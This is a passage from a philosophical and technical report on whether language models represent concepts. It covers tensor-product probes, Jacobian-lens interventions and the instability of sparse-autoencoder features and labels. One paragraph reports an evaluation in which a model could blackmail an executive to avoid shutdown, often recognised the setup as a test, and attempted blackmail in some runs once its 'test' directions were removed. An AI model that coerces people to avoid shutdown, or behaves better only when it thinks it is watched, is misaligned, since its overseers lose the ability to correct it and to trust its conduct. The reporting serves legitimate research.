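Adding the vectors for John and Mary would give $(4,3)$ in both cases and lose the information about who loves whom. The tensor product keeps it, and a simple calculation recovers the parts. To find the lover in the first table, we multiply the table by the lover vector $(1,1)$, which gives $(2,4)$, and divide by the lover vector's squared length, 2. The result is $(1,2)$, the vector for John.

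Fodor and Brian McLaughlin replied in 1990 that John is not really in the table. Writing the sentence "John loves Mary" requires writing "John", but the table contains just four numbers, and John's $(1,2)$ is not among its rows or columns. They argued that a part that exists only in the theorist's calculation cannot cause anything, so it cannot explain why thought is systematic. One could answer them by replacing John's contribution to a network's activations with someone else's and checking whether the network then behaves as if its input had named that other person.

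### Looking for tensor products in trained networks

Smolensky and three colleagues have now run experiments of this kind on networks that nobody designed to use tensor products. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, use a method with three steps:

1. Guess which fillers and roles a network's activations encode. For a list of letters, the fillers might be the letters and the roles their positions.
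2. Train another model, which can compute only tensor products followed by a fixed linear transformation, to reproduce the network's activations as closely as possible.
3. Feed these reproductions to the rest of the network in place of its own activations, and check whether it still gives the right answer.

The method can fail, which makes its successes informative. The researchers trained ten networks to reverse lists of letters. When the roles were positions counted from both ends of the list, the reproductions worked at least 99.98% of the time in each network. They worked poorly when the roles were positions counted only from the left, or when all letters had the same role. Across four kinds of small network and three tasks, counting from both ends gave an average accuracy of at least 97.3%.

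McCoy and colleagues then tested GPT-OSS-20b, an openly available language model from OpenAI, on arithmetic, syllogisms, predicting the output of code, and transforming English sentences in three ways. They replaced the model's activations for the variable part of the input in every layer. With the best set of roles, accuracy on each task stayed within 2.4 percentage points of the unmodified model's.

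Their interventions are the most direct response to Fodor and McLaughlin. In one, the model reads "The economists stopped the polite tourists" and has to put the sentence into the present tense. The researchers subtract the vector for "polite" as an adjective of the object and add the vector for "polite" as an adjective of the subject. The model then answers as if it had read about polite economists. Moving an adjective this way worked in 98% of cases. In arithmetic, replacing the 3 in $-2 + 3 \times -4$ with an 8 changed the model's answer from $-14$ to $-34$. The average success rate over 31 types of intervention was 90.3%. Since changing one of the parts has the predicted effect on what the model does, it is hard to maintain that the parts exist only in a theorist's calculation.

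McCoy and colleagues take a middle position on the dilemma. Their view, which they call *limitivism*, is that networks approach symbol systems but realise them only approximately. One reason they give is that the interventions sometimes fail. This is weak evidence, because an intervention might also fail if the researchers had guessed the roles slightly wrong.

Stronger evidence comes from a decoder trained to reconstruct a sentence from a language model's activations at the full stop. In the middle layer of GPT-OSS, it reconstructed 71% of complex sentences exactly from the model's own activations, but 96% from tensor-product reproductions of those activations, although it had never trained on the reproductions. The real activations probably contain the same structure with added noise, which the reproductions remove. If so, a symbolic account describes these activations well but not exactly,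 much as Smolensky proposed in 1988. Fodor and Pylyshyn could still reply that the networks succeed because of their symbolic part. The remaining dispute is whether the deviations from symbolic structure also help the networks succeed, which these experiments don't test.

### Has the model recombined anything?

A tensor product could describe a network that had learned each pairing of a word and a position separately. To rule this out, McCoy and colleagues withheld some pairings when they trained their analysis model. For example, the training data might never include the letter C in third place. If the network had no uniform way of combining letters with positions, the analysis model could place the letters from withheld pairings only by chance. With $n$ such letters, it would be right at most once in $n!$ attempts, or one in six for three letters. In GPT-OSS, the analysis model did much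 better than this on every task except arithmetic.

But the language model had no such gaps in its training. The result shows that it encodes familiar combinations in a uniform way, but the generality constraint requires it to handle new combinations, which the result does not show. Earlier studies give reasons to doubt that it could. In 2020 Najoung Kim and Tal Linzen found that networks which had encountered "hedgehog" only as the subject of a sentence often made mistakes when it was the object. They trained those networks from scratch on a small artificial language, so the result may not carry over to today's models. This is hard to check because a large language model is trained on so much text that it is difficult to find ordinary words that never appeared together in it.

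The fillers in these experiments are also words, numbers and letters. To put a sentence into the passive, a model has to identify which word is the subject, but it can treat "doctor" as a string that goes in a certain place. Evans's constraint is about thoughts, so a closer test would be whether the filler vector for "doctor" still works in a task where the text uses "physician".

### Representing what the text does not mention

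Camp and Shea both require that a thinker can use a concept when nothing in front of her prompts it. A language model always has some text in front of it, so the nearest equivalent is to represent something that the text doesn't mention and to use it on the way to an answer. In July 2026 a team at Anthropic published a large set of experiments on this. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, look for internal states that a model is in a position to put into words. Their tool, the *Jacobian lens*, relies on the average effect of a layer's activations on the model's final ones:

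$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial \mathbf{h}_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial \mathbf{h}_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t$$

Here $\mathbf{h}_{\ell,t}$ is the activation vector in layer $\ell$ at token $t$, and the derivative measures how much a small change to it alters the final layer's activations at the same token or a later one. The team averaged this derivative across a thousand passages of text. Combining $J_\ell$ with the model's fixed rule for turning final activations into tokens gives one direction for each token in its vocabulary. Moving an activation along the direction for "spider" makes the model more likely, on average across contexts, to produce "spider" now or later. The researchers use the name *J-space* for the set of activations that can be made by combining a few of these directions.

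Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with 8. The lens detects "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed to 6. On 50 prompts of this kind, swapping the intermediate concept changed the answer as predicted in 70% of cases for Sonnet 4.5 and 54% for the smaller Haiku 4.5.

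Swapping the animals took effect in earlier layers than swapping the numbers, which suggests that the model first works out the animal and then uses it. If the "spider" direction already contained some of the direction for "8", both swaps should have taken effect at the same depth.

Models can also represent something unrelated to the words they are producing. Gurnee and colleagues told Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about an old painting. In the middle of the word "crookedly", the strongest direction in a range of layers was the one for "orange". When they asked it to work out $3^2-2$ while copying, "nine" appeared in the middle layers and "seven" in later ones. Without these instructions, the target words hardly ever appeared. This is more than recognising a stimulus, but it is no more detached than the jays' searches, since the model was told what to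 think about.

Cussins's question about how many tasks one state can serve also has a partial answer. The researchers replaced the model's direction for "France" with its direction for "China" in prompts that asked for the country's capital, language or continent. The same swap made the model give the answer for China each time. But across 16 such questions, about countries, months, animals and number words, swapping produced the right new answer in only 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the researchers doubled the strength of the swap. The swap worked best for countries and worst for number words. Most failures came when the original direction was weak, so either the model does not use these states for those questions or the lens has picked out the wrong direction.

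### Information that a model uses but cannot report

A model's representation of Spanish is not necessarily available for all tasks that depend on a text being in Spanish. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 a Spanish passage and swapped the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French". The model answered "French" when asked which language the passage was in, and named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language. But it continued the passage in fluent Spanish and still detected when a French sentence interrupted the text. So the model also has information about the language that does not depend on the swapped direction, and it uses that information for writing but not for answering questions.

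In other cases, the lens detects a concept only when the model is asked about it. A model that continues a text with fixed-width lines has to keep track of how many characters it has written. Yet no numbers appear in the J-space as it writes, and changing the directions for numbers doesn't affect where it breaks the line. When asked how long a line is, the model answers 46, numbers appear in the J-space, and replacing the forties with the sixties changes the answer to 65.

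The team split each concept's activation vector, recorded when the model was about to write about that concept, into a part inside the J-space and the rest. The part inside carried only 6 to 7% of the variance, but swapping it for another concept's brought the new concept into the model's top five answers in 59% of trials. Swapping the rest did so in 5%.

Removing the ten strongest J-space directions at every token, except those for words the model was about to produce, gave similar results. Sonnet 4.5 could still judge the sentiment of a text, answer multiple-choice questions and find answers in a passage, but in the most severe version, its accuracy on questions with an unspoken intermediate step fell to nearly zero. It did much better on mathematical problems if it could write out the steps, so it had lost the ability to work through steps without writing them down more than the ability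 to reason. Anthropic's public summary therefore overstated the result when it said that Claude "lost its higher-order cognitive functions".

These results resemble the case of tacit grammar, in which speakers use a rule that they cannot state or combine with their other beliefs. However, speakers cannot state the rule no matter how often they are asked, whereas a model can bring the length of a line into the J-space as soon as a question requires it. The results also mean that "Spanish" may be an accurate label for two features that do different jobs. If a researcher steers one of them and the model keeps writing Spanish, the label may still be right. But a reader who trusts the label could wrongly expect a feature that controls what the model writes to control its answers as well, or the reverse.

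What the lens misses may still be conceptual. The lens has directions only for single tokens, so "prompt injection" (hiding instructions in text that a model will read) shows up as two separate words. It also finds little in roughly the first third of the layers, which might be a fact about the models or a limitation of the method. The lens also doesn't show how active concepts are combined, the gap that Chalmers illustrated with "kill" and "humans". Tensor products might supply the missing structure, but Gurnee and colleagues leave that question to future work.

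Anthropic ran the experiments on its own models. Two outside neuroscientists, Dehaene and Naccache, questioned the team during the work. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), they report that the team made some of its findings after they had written their first draft, partly in response to their queries. Readouts for openly available models are public, so other researchers can try the method.

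### Unifying appearances and general-purpose operations

Some philosophers think a feature can amount to conceptual understanding without passing such demanding tests. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, start from Wittgenstein's remark that one kind of understanding consists in "seeing connections". They say a model has a basic conceptual understanding of the Golden Gate Bridge, for example, if it connects many descriptions and pictures of the bridge, across languages, to one feature and uses that feature to produce better output. They think the bridge latent qualifies, given the inputs that activate it most strongly and the effects of steering it.

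This criterion is easy to meet. A spam filter that maps twenty misspellings of a drug's name to one unit, and blocks the message when that unit is active, also unifies different appearances and uses the result, but most people would not say that it understands what the drug is. Beckmann and Queloz can reply that they mean the first of three tiers, and that a model reaches the next only by connecting features into facts, as when it links Michael Jordan with basketball. But a model could store that link without being able to represent Jordan playing cricket. Unification does show that a feature responds to more than one form of words, so it is useful evidence against rival labels such as "coff". On its own, it supports only the claim that the model has what the philosopher Florian Boge calls a concept proxy, a state that serves some of the functions of a concept without being one. Beckmann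 and Queloz themselves stress that a model's understanding remains radically different from ours.

In "Moving beyond content-specific computation in artificial neural networks" (2023), Shea looks at the kind of computation a network performs rather than at its features. He calls a step *content-specific* if it is reliable only because of what the representations are about. Inferring "it barks" from "it is a dog" is content-specific, but inferring "this is a B" from "all As are Bs" and "this is an A" is not, because it works whatever A and B stand for. Shea argues that a basic deep network performs only content-specific steps, and that human conceptual thought combines both kinds.

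Current language models seem to do more than a basic network. GPT-OSS can work out what a short program returns, even though the programmer could have assigned any list of letters to either variable. It also solved 76% of the syllogisms it was given, which were about things like gamblers and painters, so knowing the facts would not have helped.

One could object that a large enough collection of content-specific steps would produce the same behaviour as an operation that works on any content. Researchers can test this by using contents for which no such steps could exist, such as syllogisms with invented words, and checking whether the same internal operation handles them. Shea's distinction is also about what a system does with a representation. Some philosophers would still allow that a system has a concept of a dog, though a poor one, if it could only go from "dog" to "barks", "has fur"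 and "chases squirrels".

### Different answers for different tests

Language models have a great many concepts by the weakest test, which requires only that a system tell Fs from other things and act on the difference. Frogs and spam filters also pass this test, so we learn little about a system from its passing.

Evidence of recombination is good for words in familiar positions but much weaker for new combinations, or for meanings as opposed to words. Researchers would need to control a model's training text to show whether it can represent that *a* is G when *a* and G appeared only separately in that text.

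The evidence for detached use in neural networks is better than any available for animals, because researchers can change an unstated intermediate step and see the answer change accordingly. But the evidence is about particular states, so the same model may pass this test with "spider" and fail it with a feature that helps it continue a text in Spanish.

The researchers chose J-space directions for their effect on what a model is likely to say, so these directions are almost guaranteed to be available for report. The finding that they also matter for reasoning is more informative. It supports the claim that these states are concepts, but gives less support to the same claim about features chosen in other ways, which may or may not play both roles.

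McDowell's test, which requires a thinker to justify her judgments, is the hardest to apply. A language model can produce a justification for nearly anything, so the test depends on whether the model acted on the reason it gives. Gurnee and colleagues describe a case where it partly did. They put Sonnet 4.5 in a fictional office where it could blackmail an executive who was about to shut it down. It never did so in 180 runs, and in 71% of them it wrote that the situation was a test. When the researchers removed directions for words like "fake" and "scenario", it wrote this in only 3% of runs, and tried blackmail in 13 of 180. In most of the other runs it still refused, now giving the reason that blackmail is wrong.

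## Choosing which part of a network to name

As the case of the Spanish passage showed, one word can fit more than one thing inside a model, so anyone using a word as a label has to decide what to attach it to. The label could go on a single neuron, a direction, a latent of a sparse autoencoder, or a group of latents that only make sense together.

### Neurons

Neurons are the obvious place to start, because they are part of the network's design and everyone who opens the same network finds the same ones. Early results were encouraging. In 2014 Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus visualised the units of an image classifier and found that early layers detected edges and later ones responded to more complex patterns (Barez, Wu and colleagues, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026). Soon afterwards, other researchers found neurons in text networks that tracked quotation marks, brackets or line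 length. By 2020 Chris Olah and colleagues were writing about neurons dedicated to recognising dogs, and they regarded the units of an image classifier as separate concepts that the network combines in something like logical reasoning.

Much of their evidence came from *activation maximisation*. A program starts with an arbitrary image and adjusts its pixels step by step to make one neuron activate as strongly as possible, and a person then says what the resulting picture looks like. Freiesleben discusses a neuron for which three runs, with slightly different starting points and objectives, produced pictures resembling cat heads, the fronts of cars and the bodies of bees. Someone who had run the program only once might have labelled this neuron "car". Researchers call a neuron *polysemantic* if it responds to several unrelated properties.

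Whether properties are unrelated depends partly on the words we have for them. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a recent argument by Nick Cammarata that a well-known cat-and-car neuron detects a single shape that cats and cars share. If he is right, the neuron should also respond to other things with that shape, as the frog's convexity detector responds to a pellet.

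David Bau and colleagues tested neurons more systematically in 2017. They used images in which people had marked the regions showing, for example, grass or an airplane. For each unit, they compared the marked region $A$ with the region $B$ where the unit activated most strongly:

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

This score, the *intersection over union*, is 1 if the regions coincide and 0 if they don't overlap. Bau and colleagues counted a unit as matching a concept if the score was above 0.04. For two regions of equal size, that means an overlap of only about 8% of each. Their best examples scored at most 0.3, an overlap of a little under half. In ResNet, the network with the most matches, only about a quarter of the concepts matched any unit, while up to 37 units matched "airplane". In a later experiment, removing units reduced accuracy on the relevant class by about 8% on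 average, though by 50% in one case.

Freiesleben concludes that networks may well learn human concepts but probably do not represent them in individual units. His evidence comes mostly from image classifiers. Part of it is weaker than it looks, because removing one of 37 units that carry similar information about airplanes should make little difference even if all of them matter. Freiesleben expects that removing all 37 would also do little harm, but he infers this from the averages. There is still a strong case against the label "the airplane neuron", because it implies that there is only one. Templeton and colleagues inspected random neurons in Claude 3 Sonnet, and their results suggest that language models do not represent human concepts in individual units either.

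### Directions

A direction can mix any number of neurons, so a property spread over 37 units might still correspond to one direction. Been Kim and colleagues introduced a widely used way of finding such directions in 2018:

1. Collect images that show something, such as a basketball, and others that do not.
2. Run them through the network and record the activations of one layer.
3. Fit a flat boundary that separates the activations of the two sets.
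4. Take the direction perpendicular to this boundary.

Kim and colleagues steered along such directions and found that one classifier relied on the colour red to recognise fire engines and that another associated aprons with women.

The direction depends on the examples used to define it. If basketballs are the only orange objects in the collection, the direction might represent "orange" instead of "basketball". Adding traffic cones and a blue basketball would separate these two possibilities, though others would remain, such as "round and rough". The method also cannot reveal a property that nobody thought of, since someone has to supply the examples. As Zhang and colleagues point out, determining which inputs count as having the property also requires a threshold for how far along the direction an activation has to lie.

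### Splitting and absorption

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) don't need examples, because training picks out the directions and the encoder supplies a threshold for each. Some researchers hoped that a large enough SAE would find a network's true units. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, call such a set of units *canonical*, meaning that it is unique, leaves nothing out, and contains only units that cannot be broken down further.

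One reason for doubt is *feature splitting*. Trenton Bricken and colleagues found a latent for base64, a way of writing arbitrary data as a string of letters, digits and a few symbols. In a larger SAE they found three latents instead, one for letters in base64 strings, one for digits, and one for strings that encode ordinary text. Each of these labels can be correct, but a researcher who saw only the latent for letters might call it "base64". If 70 of every 100 base64 characters in her sample were letters, her label could have perfect precision but a recall of only 0.7. She would also be surprised to find that turning this latent off did not stop the model from recognising base64.

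*Absorption* produces a less predictable gap. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, give the example of an SAE with a general latent for words that start with L and a specific one for "lion". The general latent should activate on "lion" too, but sometimes it does not. The sparsity penalty explains why. Suppose the model represents "lion" as the sum of two perpendicular directions of length 1, one for the initial L and one for everything else about the word:

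$$\mathbf{x} = \mathbf{a}_{\text{L}} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{lion}}$$

If two latents reconstruct $\mathbf{x}$, each with an activation of 1, the penalty is $2\lambda$. A single latent that points along the diagonal $(\mathbf{a}_{\text{L}} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{lion}})/\sqrt{2}$ can reconstruct it with an activation of $\sqrt{2}$, which reduces the penalty to about $1.41\lambda$. Training therefore favours a "lion" latent that includes the information about the letter, so the general latent no longer needs to activate on "lion". The label "starts with L" still looks right on every passage where the general latent is active, and the error is visible only in words that start with L but don't activate it.

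Zhang and colleagues looked for absorption in SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. In one SAE, the best latent for words starting with "s" missed 682 such tokens, and on 306 of these a latent for the fragment "st" activated in its place. But the "st" latent also activated on "estanding", so it was not just a narrower version of the "s" latent. Nearly all the absorbing latents they found were like this, and about half of the tokens they activated on did not start with the relevant letter. So although researchers usually describe absorption as a specific latent activating in place of a general one, the two may just activate on overlapping sets of tokens.

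### Larger SAEs and different random seeds

Leask and colleagues found that the size of an SAE affects what information its latents capture, as well as how finely they divide it. They trained SAEs with between 768 and 98,304 latents on GPT-2 Small, an early language model from OpenAI, and moved latents from larger SAEs into smaller ones. Some of these latents duplicated what the smaller SAE already had. Others improved its reconstruction of the model's activations, so they added information it lacked. For instance, the SAE with 1,536 latents had one for "make sure", while the SAE with 768 had nothing similar.

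Larger SAEs can also combine properties that smaller ones represent separately. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. An SAE with six latents, one for each colour and each shape, needs two active latents to describe a blue square, while an SAE with nine latents, one for every combination, needs one. The sparsity penalty favours the second SAE, although the network may represent colour and shape separately.

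To see whether real latents are combinations of this kind, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, a *meta-SAE*, on the directions of an SAE with 49,152 latents. The meta-SAE expressed each direction as a sum of about four directions from a set of 2,304 more basic ones. It split a latent for Albert Einstein into directions for science, famous people, astronomy, German things, electricity, and words that start with a capital E. Given only the labels of a latent's parts, another language model picked the right latent from five candidates 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

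This result shows that the Einstein latent can be divided into smaller parts, but not that it consists only of these six things. The meta-SAE accounted for only 55% of the variance in the directions it was trained on, and "famous German scientist" fits Max Planck as well. Whatever distinguishes Einstein from Planck may be in the part the meta-SAE left out. How finely to divide the model's activations is a choice, and Leask and colleagues recommend trying SAEs of several sizes to see which suits the task.

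Even two SAEs of the same size can learn different latents. A number called the *seed* determines the random weights that training starts from. Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs with 32,768 latents on the same layer of Pythia 160M, a small open model, using the same data in the same order but different seeds. They paired each latent in one SAE with a latent in the other, making the pairs as similar as possible overall. They did this once by comparing encoder weights and once by comparing directions, and counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time. Only 42% of latents were shared. For SAEs with about 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B, 30% were shared.

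Some of the unshared latents were interpretable. One SAE had a latent labeled "abbreviated country name in United States Supreme Court case citations", and the label predicted its activations well. The latent paired with it in the other SAE responded to characters inside longer, often foreign, words. Someone who had trained only the second SAE might never have found the country-name property. Even when Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs, about 35% of the latents in each had no match in any of the others.

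These figures depend on the kind of SAE. Paulo and Belrose found more agreement with the older type that uses the penalty $\lambda$ than with *TopK* SAEs, which keep a fixed number of latents active. Agreement was also higher for smaller SAEs and for those trained longer. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents on GPT-2. For each latent in one SAE, they measured the share of the other 95 SAEs that contained a similar direction. This share averaged about 75%, but most latents appeared either in nearly all the other SAEs or in almost none.

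Gerasimov and colleagues also found that removing the stable latents damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The unstable latents more often responded to capital letters, punctuation or fragments of words. Although they did not reappear individually, together they covered much the same region of activation space with every seed. A latent can fail to reappear in this way if, for example, one SAE describes a three-dimensional space with three perpendicular directions and another has a latent that points midway between them. That latent's cosine similarity with each direction is $1/\sqrt{3}$, or about 0.58, so it has no match under the 0.7 rule, although it lies entirely within the space that the three directions describe. A latent that disappears with a new seed may therefore reflect something real in the model that another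 SAE divides up differently.

### Groups of latents and curved surfaces

When a property's values form an order or a cycle, the natural unit to name may be larger than a single latent. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) examined how Llama 3.1 8B represents days of the week, colours, years and temperatures. Its activations for the days lie roughly on a circle, and those for colours lie on a curved surface on which hues form a ring. Mathematicians call such smooth curves and surfaces *manifolds*. When the researchers gradually moved the model's activations from the centre of the "Wednesday" cases to the centre of the "Thursday" cases, the probabilities of its answers also changed gradually, which suggests that the model uses this arrangement.

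An idealised version shows what seven separate labels would hide. Number the days from 0 to 6 and place them on a circle of radius 1:

$$p_k = \left(\cos\frac{2\pi k}{7},\ \sin\frac{2\pi k}{7}\right)$$

Suppose latents labelled "Wednesday", "Thursday" and "Friday" each point to their own day on a circle. Activating "Wednesday" and "Friday" at half strength gives the point halfway between them, which lies in the direction of Thursday at 62% of the circle's radius. This point is 0.38 radii from Thursday and 0.78 from each of the other two days, so the model might well behave as if the day were Thursday, although the labels suggest a mixture of Wednesday and Friday. The labels are all correct, but they omit which days are neighbours, and this determines what a combination of latents does. Similarly, the labels "red", "orange" and "yellow" do not show that the model represents orange as lying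 between the other two.

An SAE can represent a circle like this in two ways. It can use a small fixed group of latents whose directions span the plane of the circle, so that no single latent represents a particular day. Or it can *tile* the circle with latents that each respond to a small part of it. Bhalla and colleagues trained five types of SAE and found a mixture of both, which they call *dilution*. Latents did tend to specialise. Among the latents for years, some responded to the last digit, and so activated every ten years, while others responded to the decade. But their ranges overlapped, several latents were partly redundant, and reconstructing a manifold took many more latents than its number of dimensions would require.

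This makes it hard to know which latents belong together. Latents that tile neighbouring parts of a circle do not have to point in similar directions, so comparing directions worked poorly. It worked better to check whether latents activated together more or less often than their overall frequencies would predict. This method recovered the groups for colours and temperature without any labels, and also found a group that reflected how uncertain a scientific measurement was. Bhalla and colleagues still call it a workaround, because many latents respond to a mixture of things. They also chose properties they expected to be continuous, so their results do not imply that there is a manifold behind a latent like "Golden Gate Bridge".

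### Matching sets of inputs to sets of latents

Zhang and colleagues offer a general way to say how well a unit fits a property, whatever the size of the unit. They define a concept as a set $C$ of inputs, which in this report's terms is the set of inputs with some property. Let $N_i$ be the set of inputs that activate latent $i$. For a group $M$ of latents, they consider the inputs that activate all of them:

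$$\theta_M = \bigcap_{i \in M} N_i$$

The group can match the property in three increasingly strict senses:

- It *detects* the property if every input in $C$ is also in $\theta_M$. This is perfect recall.
- It *separates* the property if, in addition, no other input in the data is in $\theta_M$. This is perfect recall and perfect precision.
- It *approximates* the property if $C$ and $\theta_M$ differ only slightly across the whole activation space, including regions that the data never reach.

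Zhang and colleagues prove which properties a group of latents can separate in a standard SAE, where each latent activates on one side of a flat boundary. If colours lie on a flat wheel, with grey in the middle and vivid colours around the rim, no single flat boundary can separate grey from the rest, but several can enclose it. A group of latents can therefore separate grey even if each latent also activates on many vivid colours. No group can separate "vivid colour", because a region enclosed by flat boundaries contains everything between its points, so a region that includes the whole rim also includes grey. In an experiment with artificial data, the best single latent for a surrounded cluster scored 0.41 on F1, a combined measure of precision and recall, and a group of seven scored 0.89. A latent that looks polysemantic by itself can therefore be a useful part of a larger unit.

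Matches can also run many-to-many, with several latents detecting one property and one latent detecting several properties. The definition of detection allows this, but Zhang and colleagues do not prove that it has to happen. What they prove is how the two directions of matching are related. Let $f(A)$ be all the latents that activate on every input in a set $A$. Then

$$A \subseteq \theta_M \iff M \subseteq f(A).$$

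One can always go from a property to its latents, and from those latents to the inputs that activate all of them, but these may include inputs without the property. If tigers activate three latents, and one of these also activates on cars, a researcher can get from "tiger" to that latent but not from that latent back to "tiger".

Experiments have found that many-to-many matches are common. In 36 SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, Zhang and colleagues looked for the most selective latent that activated on at least 70% of the tokens starting with a given letter. The tokens it activated on closely matched the tokens starting with that letter in only 5% of cases. For example, the latent for "b" also activated on "getBean" and "listBox". These tests were about spelling, so the figure may differ for properties related to meaning.

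Treating a property as a set of inputs makes the response claim precise, but it cannot distinguish properties that always occur together, such as "fly" and "food" in the imagined frog pond. The account can therefore help someone decide which latents to name, but not always what to call them.

### The strong feature hypothesis

In 2024 Lewis Smith, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, described the *strong feature hypothesis*, which he thought was taken for granted in much work on SAEs. According to this hypothesis, everything a network computes consists of operations on directions, and each direction represents one simple property people can understand. A large enough catalogue of labelled directions would then describe the network completely, and one could check whether a model was safe by going through the catalogue. Smith accepted the weaker claim that networks represent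 many properties as directions, but had several objections to the strong one.

Smith doubted that there is a fact about which properties are simple. "Dog" seems simple, but so does "greyhound", and it is unclear whether a network should have a direction for one, the other or both. He also argued that a longer catalogue does not necessarily improve understanding. With enough latents, an SAE could have one for every passage in its training data. He compared this to a character in a Jorge Luis Borges story who gives each number its own name and so misses the point of a number system.

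His other objections are about completeness. Some internal states may play a clear role in a computation without corresponding to anything in the input, like a program variable that counts how often a loop has run. A system can also act on something that it represents nowhere. AlphaZero, a chess program, may prefer one move to another because it searched through thousands of continuations and the first move did better on average, but perhaps no single state inside it contains that reason. Language models may not search in this way, so the example shows only that a complete catalogue of a system's representations could leave out why it acts as it does.

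A defender could drop the requirement that people can understand the properties and claim only that the network works with directions. This claim is harder to refute, but the circle of weekdays is still a problem for it. One can describe the circle with two directions, but neither represents a day or anything else that has a role of its own.

The best defence is that a set of units can be useful even if no single set is the correct one. People can divide a country into counties or postal districts, and "Rainfall is highest in this county" can be true and useful although the borders could have run elsewhere. Paulo and Belrose take this view when they call the latents of an SAE a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of the model's activations. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the latents that matter most to the model's predictions are also the ones that tend to reappear, which supports this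 view.

This defence works for claims about a particular latent, such as that it activates on references to the Golden Gate Bridge or that raising it changes the model's answers, but not for claims that depend on having found every feature. An SAE may lack a latent for deception, just as Anthropic's lacked latents for some London boroughs, and an SAE trained with another seed might have one. Training an SAE with 34 million latents also doesn't show that the model has 34 million concepts.

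### What to check before naming a feature

1. Decide what the label is for, and choose the unit accordingly. Someone who wants to know whether a text contains base64 needs the broad latent or all three narrow ones. Someone who studies how a model handles the digits needs only one of the three.
2. Collect inputs that fit the proposed label but do not activate the latent, and see which other latents are active on them. If one of these accounts for many of the misses, absorption is likely, and the label should mention the exception.
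3. Look for the latent in SAEs with a different seed and a different size. Paulo and Belrose learned from DeepMind that all the SAEs in its public Gemma Scope collection started from the same seed, so agreement among those is weaker evidence than it seems. If there is no match, check whether several latents of the other SAE together span the same direction.
4. If the property belongs to a series, such as dates, sizes or colours, measure the latent's activation across the whole series. A latent that responds most to 1985 may also respond to 1975 and 1995, in which case it is about the last digit. If neighbouring latents overlap, name the group and give the order of its members.
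5. Record the model, the layer, the SAE and the number of the latent along with the label, since the same word may fit a different latent, or none, in the next SAE.

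## Writing a label and testing what it covers

Once researchers have chosen a latent, they usually have a language model write its label. Another language model, the *judge*, then uses the label to predict when the latent activates, and the label is scored on how good these predictions are. Public directories such as Neuronpedia show the labels and scores. But a label can get a high score even if it fits only a minority of the latent's activations, depending on which passages the two models read.

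### How language models write and score labels

Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the method in 2023, when they used GPT-4 to label neurons in the older model GPT-2 XL. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes a version with these steps:

1. Take a fragment of 64 tokens from each of the first 50,000 lines of OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages. Record the feature's activation on every token, rescaled to a whole number from 0 to 10.
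2. Find the 20 fragments with the highest activations. Give five of them to GPT-4, along with the activations, and ask it to explain when the feature activates. Its answer is the label.
3. Give the label to a judge, in this case GPT-3.5, with five other strongly activating fragments and five random ones. Ask it to predict the activation on each token.
4. Compute the correlation between the predicted and the real activations. This is the score.

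If $a_t$ is the real activation on token $t$, $s_t$ is the judge's prediction, and $\bar a$ and $\bar s$ are their averages, the score is

$$\rho = \frac{\sum_t (s_t-\bar s)(a_t-\bar a)}{\sqrt{\sum_t (s_t-\bar s)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t-\bar a)^2}}$$

The score is 1 if the predictions rise and fall in exact proportion to the real activations, and about 0 if the two are unrelated. The judge has to predict the pattern of the activations but not their scale.

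Newer methods often give the judge a simpler task. In *detection*, it reads whole passages and decides which activate the latent. In *fuzzing*, it reads passages with some tokens marked and decides whether the marked tokens fit the label. All these scores are evidence only about the response claim.

A label and its score depend on which passages researchers choose. The corpus determines which passages are available, and a latent whose activation varies in fewer than 20 of the 50,000 fragments gets no label. The labelling model can detect only patterns that appear in the passages it is given. A mistake in the label lowers the score only if the passages given to the judge expose it.

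### How a weak label can score 97%

Suppose a latent is active on 1,000 of the 1,000,000 tokens in a corpus. Of its 100 strongest activations, 95 are on tokens about bridges, as are 225 of the other 900. The corpus contains 2,000 tokens about bridges. A labelling model that reads only the passages with the 20 strongest activations will find bridges in about 19 of them and reasonably label the latent "bridges".

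The numbers fix how often the latent and the label agree:

| | About bridges | Not about bridges | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent active | 320 | 680 | 1,000 |
| Latent inactive | 1,680 | 997,320 | 999,000 |
| Total | 2,000 | 998,000 | 1,000,000 |

From the top row and the left-hand column,

$$\text{precision} = \frac{95+225}{1{,}000} = 32\%, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{95+225}{2{,}000} = 16\%.$$

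So about two thirds of the latent's activations are on tokens that have nothing to do with bridges, and it is inactive on 84% of bridge-related tokens.

Now suppose that the judge takes a balanced test, with the 100 strongest active tokens and 100 random inactive ones. Assume that it applies the label perfectly and answers "active" for exactly those tokens that concern bridges. It will be right about 95 of the 100 active tokens. Only 1,680 of the 999,000 inactive tokens concern bridges, which is 0.17%, so it will be right about 99.8% of the inactive tokens on average. The score is the average of the two:

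$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{95}{100} + \frac{997{,}320}{999{,}000}\right) \approx \frac{0.950 + 0.998}{2} \approx 97\%$$

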